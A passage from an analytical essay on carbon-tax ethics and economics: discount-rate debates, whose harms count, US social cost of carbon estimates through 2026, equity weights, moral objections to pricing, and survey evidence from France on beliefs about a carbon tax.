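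Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit replied, more fundamentally, that valuing future welfare as much as our own doesn't commit us to maximizing total welfare no matter how much we must sacrifice. Most people think a stranger's life is worth as much as theirs, but they don't think they must give away most of what they own to save strangers.

If the worry is excessive sacrifice, a limit on sacrifice would address it more directly than a discount rate. Suppose a measure costs $1 today and prevents $50 of harm in a century. With Nordhaus's values, the benefit is worth 90 cents today, so we should reject the measure. Without his pure time preference, the discount rate would be 2.6% and the benefit would be worth $3.84. Pure time preference therefore determines whether we accept the measure, even though a dollar is hardly an excessive sacrifice.

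In his lecture, Arrow also developed a view closer to Parfit's than his 1% suggests. On this view, each generation accepts that it should treat all generations equally, but doesn't feel bound to sacrifice itself completely to that duty. It then acts as if it were discounting the whole future, even though it would like later generations to treat one another as equals. Its discount rate reflects how much it is willing to give up, not how much it thinks future people's welfare is worth.

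### Caring more about our own descendants

People usually care more about their children than about strangers, and we don't think worse of them for it. They may also care more about their grandchildren than about their great-great-grandchildren. Stern rejected pure time preference but thought this was the only ethical argument for it that was at all persuasive. Mogensen calls the idea discounting for kinship and defends a limited version of it.

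Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict serious harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, but would think it much worse to do so if the one were their own child.

Parfit's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that even very distant descendants should count for at least as much as strangers alive now, so their weight cannot keep shrinking towards zero. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, one person today counts as much as 1,710 descendants in 500 years. Accepting this would mean valuing one member of our own group more than 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

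Over a single century, however, Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% gives harm to people alive today only 4.4 times as much weight as the same harm to their descendants. Many parents buy their children presents with money that could have done far more good for children in poor countries. If that is permissible, a ratio of 4.4 doesn't seem outrageous. Kinship might therefore justify Nordhaus's rate for about a century, after which the rate would have to fall.

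But a Norwegian who pays a carbon tax may mostly be helping people in Bangladesh, not her own descendants. Present and future Bangladeshis are equally unrelated to her, so kinship gives her no reason to care more about those alive now. Basing the discount rate on kinship would also give different people different rates, depending on whose children they were thinking of.

Mogensen replies that all living people choose a global climate policy together. Suppose two parents must cooperate to save two of three drowning children. One child belongs to the first parent, one to the second, and the third to neither. Together the parents have most reason to save their own two children, although neither parent individually has reason to prefer the other's child to the third. Similarly, everyone in the next generation is the child of someone in this one, so humanity as a whole may have reason to put the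 next generation first. Mogensen leaves open what kind of group "humanity as a whole" is and how its reasons relate to those of its members. The reply also fits a worldwide carbon price much better than a tax adopted by one country.

If Mogensen is right, Anna and Ben could disagree about the tax without either making a moral mistake. He thinks that some partiality towards closer relatives is a duty, that much more of it is merely permissible, and that nobody has to put their own welfare above their descendants'. Anna could permissibly give her great-grandchildren's generation the same weight as her own while Ben permissibly gives it a quarter as much, and they would then want different taxes.

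### Can markets settle the rate?

Nordhaus thought it was a mistake to choose the discount rate by moral argument. He described it as the real return on capital, which "in principle" is "observable in the marketplace," and cited returns of around 6%. He also accused Stern of inconsistency. Even if the market rate were only 4%, Stern's growth forecast and his η of 1 would imply a pure time preference of 2.7%, not the 0.1% Stern used. If Nordhaus is right, the discount rate is an empirical fact that belongs in the shared model.

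The best argument for giving less weight to future harm is that the money could help future people in other ways. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs $100 and prevents $1,000 of harm in 100 years. We could instead invest $18 at 4.1% a year, which would grow to $1,000 by then, leave that to future people, and keep the other $82. Stern should prefer this too, however much he cares about future people, because they get the same benefit and we spend less.

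But somebody has to invest the $18, keep governments from spending it for a century, and pay it to the people who suffer the harm. If the fund has only a one in ten chance of surviving, it takes $180 to give them the same expected payment, and the carbon cut is cheaper. And if people would spend the money on bigger cars without a carbon tax, we can't use the return on capital to estimate what future people will receive. The compensation test had the same weakness, since a policy can pass it even if the winners never pay the losers.

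Greaves explains that we can use the return on capital to judge whether a carbon cut is better than another investment, and the Ramsey rule to judge whether it is better than consuming the money now. A cut can be better than consumption but worse than another investment. The best choice is then the other investment, if it is really an option.

Market rates also vary. Arrow notes that short-term US government debt, which carries very little risk, earned about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. At 1%, our $1,000 of harm is worth $370 today, and at 6% it is worth $3. Much of the difference between the rates is a reward for risk, so choosing between them requires judging how risky the benefits of cutting emissions are. People who share a model of those risks might still disagree about how much to pay to avoid them.

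Nordhaus also appealed to democracy. Interest rates reflect how willing people are to give up consumption now for consumption later, and he complained that Stern was overriding their choices from the position of a world planner, "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire." But someone who borrows at 6% to buy a car shows how she weighs her own consumption over the next few years, not how much she cares about people in 2126. Those people cannot influence today's interest rates. Stern's review was also advice that voters and politicians could reject, so it does not seem to have overridden anyone's choices.

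Even if market rates did reveal how much living people care about later generations, we would still have to decide whether governments should follow those preferences. The economist Stephen Marglin thought a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. Arthur Pigou, who developed the economic case for taxing pollution, thought it was also a trustee for people not yet born. Interest rates can't settle this disagreement about whose interests count. They measure what money could earn if invested elsewhere, and we can use them to decide how much future people count only if we already accept Marglin's view.

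### How far experts disagree

Stern and Nordhaus are only two people. To find out what other specialists thought, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. The 185 who gave numbers recommended values for the world as a whole over more than 100 years:

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
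| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| Aversion to inequality | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Discount rate for benefits without risk | 2% | 2.3% | 0% to 10% |

Zero was the most common answer for pure time preference, and 38% of the experts chose 0.1% or less, as Stern did. But the experts were well short of a consensus, and their answers varied very widely. Their growth forecasts also varied, so some of their disagreement about the discount rate was about facts.

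Most of the experts didn't follow the Ramsey rule. Only 36 recommended the rate that their own answers implied, and the average recommendation was 1.2 percentage points lower than the rule would give. In their comments, some said that uncertainty about growth called for a lower rate, as a precaution. Others expected clean air and undamaged nature to become scarcer compared with manufactured goods, which would make environmental damage more costly in the future. Those who raised this point recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the rest.

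Drupp and colleagues also asked experts how governments should weigh justice towards future generations against expected returns on financial assets. On average, the experts gave justice 62% of the weight. An expert who relied only on justice would typically recommend a discount rate two percentage points lower than one who relied only on financial returns. A good part of the disagreement about the discount rate therefore comes from the dispute about whether to use market rates.

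The experts were more willing to compromise than their first choices suggest. About 77% could accept a rate of 2%, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Of the experts, 58% could accept Stern's 1.4%, and 31% could accept 4.5%, a rate Nordhaus used in later work. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) also found strong support for 2% in a survey of philosophers.

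Over a century, the difference between 1% and 3% is large. The $1,000 of harm is worth $370 at 1%, $138 at 2% and $52 at 3%. Two experts near opposite ends of that range would want very different carbon taxes, although both might tolerate a tax based on 2%.

### Averaging the rates

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that when nobody is sure of the right discount rate, we should average the present values that different rates produce rather than the rates themselves. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he was skeptical of Stern's low rate but stressed how unsure economists were about which rate to use.

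Suppose we think that 1.4% and 4.1% are equally likely to be right. The average of the two rates is 2.75%. But the average of $249 and $18 is about $133, which is what we would get from a single rate of 2.0%. Over longer periods, the equivalent rate falls further:

| Years until the harm | Value at 1.4% | Value at 4.1% | Average value | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $870 | $669 | $770 | 2.7% |
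| 100 | $249 | $18 | $133 | 2.0% |
| 200 | $62 | $0.32 | $31 | 1.7% |
| 500 | $0.96 | almost $0 | $0.48 | 1.5% |

The high rate gives very distant harm almost no weight, so the average weight on that harm comes almost entirely from the low rate. Someone who gives Stern's values even a small chance of being right should therefore use a rate close to his for the very distant future.

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values gives the opposite result. A dollar invested for a century grows to about $4 at 1.4% and $56 at 4.1%, or $30 on average. Using that average, it is worth spending only $34 today to prevent $1,000 of harm a century from now, which is equivalent to a single rate of 3.5%. The equivalent rate rises towards the higher of the two rates as the period gets longer. Neither way of averaging is obviously wrong, but they give taxes of $133 and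 $34 from the same two rates.

Greaves reports that most economists who have worked on this puzzle now think something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, although they disagree about why and under what conditions. Much of that work is about uncertainty over facts, such as future growth. Growth may be low, in which case future people will be poorer than we expect and money will be worth more to them.

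It is less clear that we should average over values. Weitzman applied his method to the opinions of 2,160 economists and treated them all as estimates of one true rate. But Stern thought pure time preference was unjustified, so he didn't regard 1.5% as an estimate that might turn out to be accurate. Drupp and colleagues cite work showing that the right way to weight experts' answers depends on whether they disagree about values or forecasts, and a single recommended rate doesn't show which kind of disagreement lies behind it.

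Averaging also requires probabilities, and people may disagree about those too. If Anna gives Stern's rate a 90% chance of being right and Ben gives it 10%, she values the harm at $226 and he values it at $41. Over very long periods, their equivalent rates both approach 1.4%, but Anna still values the harm about nine times as much as Ben does.

### Planners who might change their minds

Millner (2020) proves a more ambitious result in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*. Planners who have their own views about pure time preference and inequality, but admit that those views might change, must all agree on the discount rate for the very distant future.

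An earlier version of the paper, Millner, in *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, contains a simple example with two planners. Each planner's assessment V depends on this year's welfare U, plus next year's assessment multiplied by a discount factor β. An ordinary planner assumes that she will judge next year by the same values as today. In Millner's model, she gives weight *w* to her own view next year and 1 − w to the other planner's:

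V₁(this year) = U₁ + β₁ × [w × V₁(next year) + (1 − w) × V₂(next year)]

The second planner's assessment has the same form. In the earlier version, the planners give weight to each other's views because they don't want to impose their own on the future. In the published version, they do it because they may change their minds.

The rates converge because next year's planner will also allow for a change of mind the year after, and so on. A judgment about harm in 2126 has to allow for a hundred possible changes of mind, so the planners' starting views matter less the further ahead they look.

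Suppose Anna has a pure time preference of 0.1% and Ben has one of 1.5%, and both have an η of 1 and expect growth of 1.3%. If they are certain of their values, Anna puts the $1,000 of harm at $249 and Ben puts it at $63. Now suppose each allows a 2.5% chance every year of switching to the other's view, or about one change of mind every 40 years. Under Millner's equations, Anna's figure falls to about $152 and Ben's rises to about $116. They agree on a long-run discount rate of about 2%, made up of 0.7% for pure time preference and 1.3% for growth.

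A small amount of doubt makes a large difference. Without that doubt, Anna's figure would be four times Ben's for harm one century away and 16 times his for harm two centuries away. With it, her figure remains about 30% higher than his even for the most distant harm, because under the theorem their rates converge but their valuations do not.

Planners who disagree about inequality can also agree on the long-run rate. As long as consumption keeps growing, that rate depends on the lowest η any of them holds. So if Stern and Nordhaus were both open to changing their minds, they would both use Stern's η of 1 for the very distant future.

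The theorem requires each planner to give some weight, at least indirectly, to every rival view, so it does not cover someone who would never change her mind. It also assumes that the mix of views stays the same over time. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, accept that some moral disagreements about discounting may never go away and recommend combining the rival views instead. That could produce a single discount rate, but people would still have to agree on how to combine the views.

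The assumption that a planner should respect her future judgment is also questionable. If Anna expects to change her mind because she will hear a better argument, it makes sense to give her later view some weight today. But she might expect to become more selfish as she gets older, or to believe whatever her friends believe. If Ramsey had thought he might come to favor pure time preference, but only because his imagination had weakened, he would have had no reason to change his discount rate in advance.

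## Who counts, and whether only effects matter

Suppose Anna and Ben share a model of a carbon tax and agree to discount future harm at 2% a year. They could still want very different taxes, because the discount rate sets only how much a dollar of harm counts in each year. They also have to decide whose harm to include and whether a dollar of harm counts the same no matter who suffers it.

### Citizens or everyone

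A government might count only harm to its own citizens because it acts on their behalf, as a lawyer acts for a client. Norwegians pay for Norway's health service, and few people think it should treat patients in Peru on the same terms as patients in Oslo. By the same reasoning, the United States could set its carbon tax based only on the harm American emissions do to Americans.

A carbon tax differs from foreign aid because it reduces harm we cause, and most people think we have a stronger duty not to harm strangers than to help them. A town may spend its whole budget on its own schools, but it may not pipe sewage into the next town's drinking water, even though nobody there votes in its elections. So Anna and Ben could agree on how much to spend on foreign aid and still disagree about whether the tax should reflect harm in Bangladesh.

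It is also hard to say who counts as "us". Robert and Zeckhauser cite the American debate about health insurance, in which people disagreed about whether to count immigrants living in the country illegally. A government that counts all the harm inside its borders includes those immigrants but leaves out its own citizens abroad.

### The same models with different answers

The US government has provided something close to a natural experiment on standing. The Obama administration estimated the social cost of carbon with three models: DICE (which Nordhaus built), PAGE (which Stern's review used) and FUND. The first Trump administration ran the same three models. It changed two assumptions, counting only harm inside the United States and using higher discount rates (S&P Global, 2020).

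In 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two administrations' figures. The table adds later figures. All the figures are for a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Estimate | Whose harm | Discount rate | Value per tonne | Dollar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration | Worldwide | 3% | $50 | 2018 |
| First Trump administration | United States | 3% | $7 | 2018 |
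| First Trump administration | United States | 7% | about $1 | 2018 |
| Biden administration, interim (2021) | Worldwide | 3% | $51 | 2020 |
| EPA revision (2023) | Worldwide | starts at 2% | $190 | 2020 |

Counting only American harm cut the estimate from $50 to $7. S&P Global attributed that drop partly to a higher discount rate, but both figures use a 3% rate. Raising the rate to 7% then cut the estimate to about $1. The power company that could avoid emitting a tonne for $15 would do so under a $50 tax but not under a $7 one.

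The experiment is imperfect because DICE treats the world as a single region, so EPA had to assume that a tenth of the harm in that model fell on the United States. Resources for the Future, a research organization specializing in environmental economics, also objected that the domestic figure ignores how harm abroad spreads to Americans and how American policy affects what other countries do.

Because of these effects, someone who cares only about Americans might want a tax well above $7. Suppose it costs $30 to avoid a tonne of emissions in Ohio. If other countries don't respond, Americans gain $7 and the cut isn't worth it to them. But if each tonne that the United States avoids persuades other countries to avoid four more, Americans gain five times $7, or $35, and the cut is worth making. Whether other countries would respond like this is a factual question, so a shared model would include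 the answer. That answer could bring a nationalist and a cosmopolitan closer to agreement on the tax without changing the values of either.

The Biden administration's interim figure was the Obama figure adjusted for inflation, so the return from $7 to about $50 again came from a decision about whose harm to count. EPA's 2023 revision is harder to interpret because the agency also replaced the models. At a 2.5% discount rate, the interim estimate was $76 and the revised one was $120, so the new models account for part of the rise to $190 and the lower discount rate for much of the rest. EPA chose the lower rate partly on factual grounds, relying on evidence that interest rates had fallen.

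### No official price

On January 20, 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the federal estimates and withdrew its guidance. That May, Clark (2025), the White House's acting head of regulatory review, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. The memo said that agencies should normally consider only domestic effects, and that even where a court required them to measure emissions, they should not convert the harm into dollars. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the memo ended the use of the $190 figure.

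Clark's main reason was uncertainty about how far emissions change the climate, how much damage results, how fast economies will grow and which discount rate to use. He thought setting such uncertain figures beside more concrete costs would mislead the public. His doubts are a good reason not to treat $190 as precise, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify leaving the harm out. If a tonne is equally likely to do no harm or $100 of harm, the expected harm is $50.

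EPA followed this approach in February 2026, when it repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles along with the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that these gases threaten public health and welfare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055 but did not put a dollar value on the harm. Across the four scenarios EPA modeled, the repeal's estimated net effect ranged from a $180 billion loss to a $920 billion gain.

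We can roughly estimate how counting the harm would change the most favorable scenario if we ignore inflation and the timing of the emissions. If each tonne does $7 of harm, the extra emissions do $58 billion in total, and the repeal still has a large net benefit. At $50 a tonne, they do $415 billion of harm, and the repeal still has a net benefit. At $190, they do almost $1.6 trillion, and the repeal has a net loss of more than $650 billion.

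The other numbers are also disputed. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks alone would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. This differs from EPA's estimate partly because EPA counted only the first two and a half years of a vehicle's fuel savings. EPA also argued that the repeal would change global temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future replied that small changes from many policies add up.

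Counting only Americans can't explain the $0 as it can the $7, because a government that does so still has to count the harm that warming does to Americans. Nor can it explain why EPA left out the health effects of soot and smog from vehicles, which fall mostly on people nearby. In November 2026 Resources for the Future put the air pollution harm from repealing the standards for light vehicles and power plants at about $780 billion.

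EPA finished repealing most of its 2024 standards for power plants in September 2026, and the repeal took effect on November 16. EPA estimated the savings at $160 billion, according to GAO's review of the rule, *Environmental Protection Agency*. In *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) accuse the agency of using that figure to hide $2.2 trillion in effects, though their organization, the Natural Resources Defense Council, is suing EPA over the repeal. As of December 2026, the federal government has no standard estimate of the social cost of carbon.

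### Animals and people who might never exist

Economic estimates of climate damage usually count harm to animals only when it affects people. The loss of a coral reef adds to the social cost of carbon if tourists would pay to see the reef or fishers sell what they catch there, but the estimates leave out harm to the fish themselves. Many utilitarians, starting with Jeremy Bentham, have thought that suffering matters regardless of species.

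Someone who counts animals' welfare won't necessarily want a higher carbon tax. Warming kills some animals and helps others spread. Many wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully, so it isn't clear whether a larger population is better for the animals in it. We would need to know much more about their lives, and how to weigh a week of suffering for a thousand fish against $100 for a person.

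People who want to protect nature can judge the same effects differently, depending on whether they give standing to individual animals or to ecosystems. Suppose a carbon tax makes a wind farm profitable. Its turbines kill 100 common birds a year, but the lower emissions help save a rare alpine meadow. Anna, who cares about individual animals, may count this as a loss, while Ben, who cares about species and habitats, counts it as a gain.

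Future people raise a further puzzle, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. A carbon tax changes where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. A woman whose house floods in 2150 might never have been born if her ancestors had adopted the tax, so their failure to adopt it did not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

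If Ben thinks a policy can be bad only when it is worse for some particular person, he will give this woman's loss little or no weight, even with a discount rate of zero. Anna may agree with him about what the tax would do but think it is better for people in 2150 to live safely, whoever they turn out to be. I find Anna's view much more plausible, because Ben's would excuse almost any harm to the distant future.

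### A dollar lost by a poor person

Once we know whose losses count, we can ask how much each dollar counts. Economists who want to give more weight to poor people's losses often multiply each person's gain or loss by an equity weight:

wᵢ = (c* / cᵢ)^η

Here cᵢ is the person's yearly consumption, c* is the consumption of a reference person whose weight is 1, and η, which also appears in the Ramsey rule, is aversion to inequality. A policy's total effect is the sum of the weighted gains and losses.

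Suppose an American driver consumes $50,000 a year and a Bangladeshi farmer consumes $5,000. Avoiding a tonne of emissions would cost the driver $60 and save the farmer from $20 of harm. With the driver as the reference person, the result depends on η:

| Aversion to inequality | Weight on the farmer's dollars | Weighted benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $20 | −$40 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | $63 | +$3 |
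| 1 | 10 | $200 | +$140 |
| 2 | 100 | $2,000 | +$1,940 |

An η of about 0.48 is enough to justify the cut. The median expert on discounting chose 1.

Leaving out the weights isn't neutral, because it sets η to zero. This is also hard to defend for an economist who discounts on the usual grounds that our descendants will be richer, since counting the driver's dollar and the farmer's dollar equally ignores the same kind of difference between people alive today.

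Governments follow different practices. Germany's estimate was $218 a tonne for 2016, according to Resources for the Future, partly because it gives extra weight to some of the people harmed and uses a discount rate that falls over time. In 2023 the Biden administration allowed American agencies to use weights with an η of 1.4, which would count each of the farmer's dollars about 25 times. The Trump administration has gone back to the 2003 guidance, which calls for a description of who gains and loses instead of weights.

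The choice of reference person can cause confusion. If we use the farmer instead of the driver, the harm the farmer avoids is worth $20 and the driver's cost is worth $6. The cut is still worth making, by the same ratio of ten to three. But the weighted harm is now $20, where it was $200 in the driver's dollars. If we publish only the $20, anyone who compares it with the driver's unweighted cost of $60 will wrongly reject the cut.

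Anyone who accepts equity weights as a reason for a higher carbon tax should also accept large transfers from rich to poor. With an η of 1, it would be worth taking $60 from the driver even if only $7 reached the farmer. Few voters in rich countries support transfers on that scale. If the driver is willing to give up $60, the farmer would be better off with $60 in cash than with $20 less harm. As with investing for future people, this is a reason to reject the tax only if somebody will send the money.

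The comparison with cash also leaves out something many people care about. Besides being a rich person who could help a poor one, the driver produces exhaust that is part of the reason the farmer needs help.

### A fee or a fine

The argument for agreement depends on the assumption that people rank policies only by their effects. Some familiar objections to a carbon tax fit that assumption. On the economics site Econlib (2021), David Henderson argued that a tax might be the cheapest way to cut emissions without being the cheapest way to deal with warming. If cooling the planet directly cost $1 billion, a tax costing hundreds of billions would be wasteful, and it wouldn't reward whoever invented the cheaper method. One reader replied that cooling the planet would leave the oceans just as acidic. People who shared a model could settle most of this dispute.

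Agreement on a carbon tax's effects couldn't settle the complaint that the tax puts a price on something people shouldn't be able to buy. The philosopher Michael Sandel made a similar complaint about emissions trading in 1997. He distinguished a fee, such as a parking charge, which is just a price, from a fine, which expresses disapproval. Someone who pays a fine for littering has still done wrong. Critics of carbon pricing worry that it turns harm to other people into an ordinary purchase.

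The worry that a carbon tax sells permission to pollute is partly about effects. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centers began to charge parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. If a carbon tax similarly made people feel entitled to pollute, it might cut emissions less than expected. But people who agreed on the tax's effects would already have accounted for that reaction. The remaining objection is that selling permission to harm people is wrong even if emissions fall by as much as everyone hoped.

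This is more convincing for some emissions than for others. Nobody can live without causing any, and heating a bedroom in January isn't like dumping rubbish in a park. A price seems suitable for something acceptable in moderation, but less so for a private jet flight to a party, where a $190 tax would hardly trouble the passenger. Someone who feels this difference might support the tax and also want to ban certain luxuries, even if the ban cut emissions at a higher cost than the tax.

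### Who should pay

A tax and a subsidy can give a company the same incentive to cut emissions. A government could charge a cement maker $50 for every tonne it emits, or pay it $50 for every tonne it avoids. The subsidy might attract more cement makers in the long run, but suppose the government limits it to existing plants so that emissions are the same under both policies. Many people would still object to paying a company to stop harming others.

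Ben might prefer a carbon tax to a subsidy for the polluting company because he dislikes the company getting richer, which is an effect of the subsidy. We can test this by supposing that the government adjusts other taxes until everyone has exactly as much money under the subsidy as under the carbon tax. If Ben no longer minds which policy the government chooses, he was worried about the distribution of money. If he still prefers the carbon tax, he thinks it matters that the polluter pays because of the harm it did.

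The economist Ed Dolan holds a view of this kind in *Why Libertarians should support a carbon tax*. He thinks that even after polluters have made all the cuts in pollution that are worth their cost, they should pay for any harm that remains, "efficient or not". He quotes the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who called air pollution that damages people or property "an invasive act."

Efficiency alone doesn't require charging the polluter. Suppose smoke from a workshop does $100 of damage to a neighbor's laundry. A filter would cost $150, but the neighbor could dry the laundry indoors for $40, which is the cheapest solution. Someone who cares only about efficiency will accept that solution whoever pays the $40, while someone who shares Dolan's principle will want the workshop to pay it.

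But the principle, applied strictly, doesn't support the usual carbon tax. If pollution is an invasion, the victims should get the money. A dividend goes to the driver's neighbors, not to the Bangladeshi farmer. Dolan would prefer to use the revenue to cut taxes on wages or profits, which doesn't compensate the farmer either. The tax also charges people for today's emissions but not for the past emissions that have already warmed the planet.

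Libertarians often prefer lawsuits, because a court can make a polluter compensate the people it harmed. Dolan thinks this works for a factory and its neighbors but not for millions of emitters and billions of victims, since nobody can trace a particular farmer's loss to a particular car. American states and cities have tried suing fossil fuel companies instead. In October 2026 the Supreme Court was considering whether they may, according to Law360's *EPA's Climate Retreat Sidelined As Justices Weigh State Torts*.

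### Who may impose the tax

People can also accept that a tax would do good but deny that the government has the right to impose it. Some objections of this kind are legal. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) concluded that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorize the agency to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change. Congress could answer that objection by passing a law, and a carbon tax would need one anyway.

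When EPA proposed to repeal its remaining power plant standards, it argued both that Congress had never given it the authority to set them and that eliminating all carbon dioxide emissions from American power plants would have "no meaningful effect" on the climate (EPA 2026). Better evidence about the climate could refute the second claim without affecting the first, which is about the law.

The moral objection is harder to answer. Some libertarians believe that even a tax that benefits everyone is wrong, because it takes people's property without their consent. Dolan replies that most libertarians reluctantly accept a government that runs courts and an army, and that a carbon tax protects people from harm in much the same way as they do. This should persuade someone who already accepts taxes to pay for the courts, but it won't persuade an anarchist.

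Many people care about how a tax comes into force as well as what it does. Suppose Congress could pass a $50 carbon tax after a long debate, or a president could impose the same tax by decree. Emissions, prices and every household's income would be the same either way. Some people who would support the first tax would oppose the second. They might fear that the next decree would be worse, which is a prediction about effects. But they might also think a president has no right to tax people without their representatives' approval, even if no other decree ever follows.

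### Writing the objections into the outcomes

One reply, which philosophers call consequentializing, is that all these people do care only about effects, if we describe the effects fully enough. The outcome can include the fact that people paid a tax their legislature never approved, or that the money went to someone other than the victims. If Ben puts a lower value on outcomes like these, he can rank policies entirely by their outcomes and still reject the president's decree.

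The move makes Ben's objection easier to examine. Suppose he considers the lack of approval as bad as a loss of $200 per household. He should then oppose a decree that would otherwise gain each household $150 and support one that would gain $300. If he says that no gain could be large enough, he has to explain what he would do when there is a 1% chance that a court will find a tax unlawful. He can hardly refuse all such risk, since almost every law carries some.

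But the move weakens the argument that people who agree on the effects should agree on the policy. Anna and Ben can still share a model, because both accept that Congress didn't vote. They disagree about how much that matters, so their dispute about authority is now a dispute about the value of outcomes. The premise that people care only about effects is now true of almost everyone, but to value effects alike, people must now agree about authority, blame and what money should buy, as well as about emissions and incomes.

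If we keep adding facts about how a policy was made to the description of its outcomes, the argument eventually becomes circular. Before, we could describe an 11% cut in emissions without mentioning the policy that produced it, and ask whether Anna and Ben valued it equally. Now an 11% cut through a law and an 11% cut through a decree are different outcomes. If every policy has outcomes that no other policy could produce, saying that Anna and Ben value the outcomes alike means little more than saying that they rank the policies alike, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

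Under some moral views, people can also share the same model of a policy's effects and the same moral principles, yet rank the outcomes differently. Suppose Canada could prevent France and Japan from each imposing an unlawful tax, but only by imposing an equally unlawful tax itself. If unlawful taxes are equally bad everywhere, one is better than two, and Canada should impose the tax. Many people who believe in limits on government would say that Canada must still obey its own law. To express this view as a ranking of outcomes, a Canadian official has to treat Canada's violation as worse than the other two combined, while a French official has to treat France's violation as the worst.

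## What happens when citizens learn the effects

Although researchers can't give voters a full model of a carbon tax, they can tell them some of its effects, such as how much they would gain or lose, and see whether they change sides. Accurate information should reduce opposition if most of it comes from mistakes about the effects, but if it comes from values, people should learn the facts and still oppose the tax. Often neither happens because people don't believe the information.

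### A tax most people expected to lose from

For *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020), Douenne and Fabre surveyed 3,002 people in France in February and March 2019, a few months after the Yellow Vest protests began. They asked respondents about a plan to raise the carbon tax by €50 a tonne, which would add about €0.11 to a liter of gasoline, and to return all the revenue as a dividend of €110 a year to each adult. Only 10% approved, 70% disapproved, and the rest didn't know or didn't answer. Before the protests, and again later, about half of French people accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax, so opinion was unusually hostile at the time of the survey.

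Douenne and Fabre estimated from official data on household spending that 70% of households would gain money from the plan. Only 14% of respondents expected to gain, while 22% expected no effect and the rest expected to lose. Almost nine in ten expected a worse result for their own household than Douenne and Fabre estimated. On average, poorer households would gain more euros than richer ones, but only 19% of respondents thought the plan would benefit the poorest.

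The third belief is harder to call a mistake. 66% of respondents said the plan would not be effective in reducing pollution and fighting climate change, and 17% said it would. Yet respondents had a fairly good idea of how much people cut their fuel use when prices rise. From respondents' guesses, Douenne and Fabre calculated that the plan would cut emissions by 5.7 million tonnes a year, which is 0.8% of France's emissions and 0.01% of the world's. Two people who accepted those figures could reasonably disagree about whether the tax works, one saying it does because emissions fall and the other saying it doesn't because the effect on the climate would be tiny.

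### What a change of belief does

People who expect to gain from the tax are more likely to support it, but that may be because people who like the tax for other reasons are more optimistic about what it will do for them. To test whether the expectation itself causes support, Douenne and Fabre described another version of the plan, in which only adults with incomes below a limit would receive the dividend. The limit covered the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of adults, and which limit people saw was partly random. For example, someone at the 35th percentile of incomes was equally likely to see the 30% version, which would pay her nothing, and the 40% version, which would pay her a dividend.

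Suppose we compare 100 people who would receive the dividend with 100 similar people who wouldn't. In the first group, 20 more people expect not to lose money and ten more accept the tax. If eligibility affects acceptance only by changing whether people expect to lose, all ten extra acceptances must come from the 20 people whose expectations changed. The change of belief therefore raised acceptance among those 20 by 50 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but Douenne and Fabre used the same reasoning to estimate the 50-point effect mentioned earlier. They got a similar result from a separate test in which they told people whether they would probably gain or lose.

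To study beliefs about effectiveness, they told a random half of respondents that scientists agree a carbon tax would reduce pollution. Becoming convinced that the tax was effective raised acceptance by about 40 points. This estimate is much less precise because the statement changed the minds of only about one respondent in twenty. One version of the calculation gave an effect of 48 points, but the data were compatible with anything from about 3 to 93.

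Douenne and Fabre counted people as accepting the tax if they answered either "yes" or "don't know," so some of those who came to accept it may only have gone from opposing the tax to being unsure about it.

Both estimates describe only the people whose beliefs the experiment changed. One sentence about scientists is most likely to convince people who were already fairly open to the tax, and Douenne and Fabre suspect that such people were also more willing than others to accept it once convinced. The estimates based on the income limits are narrower still. In the published version, *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, they cover only people between the 10th and 60th percentiles of income.

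The income limits changed what people would receive as well as what they believed. Someone who accepts a tax that pays her a dividend and rejects one that doesn't may be right about both. The 50-point effect therefore shows that self-interest matters a great deal, and 30% of French households would learn from a shared model that they would lose from the tax.

In the 2020 paper, Douenne and Fabre forecast that 90% of people would approve of the plan if everyone believed that it was effective and helped the poor, and if every household that would gain knew that it would. This is close to an estimate of how much disagreement would remain if people shared a model. But it extends the results to people whom nothing in the survey convinced. It also relies on a correlation to estimate the effect of believing that the plan helps the poor, because telling people so didn't persuade them. In the abstract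 of the published version, Douenne and Fabre make the more cautious claim that changing beliefs "can substantially increase support."

### Good news and bad news

Douenne and Fabre told about two thirds of respondents what to expect for their own household. They based the prediction on the home's size, how it was heated and how much the household drove, and said it would be right in five cases out of six. The table shows what people believed before and after.

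| Prediction | Expected before | Then expected to gain | Then expected no effect | Then expected to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
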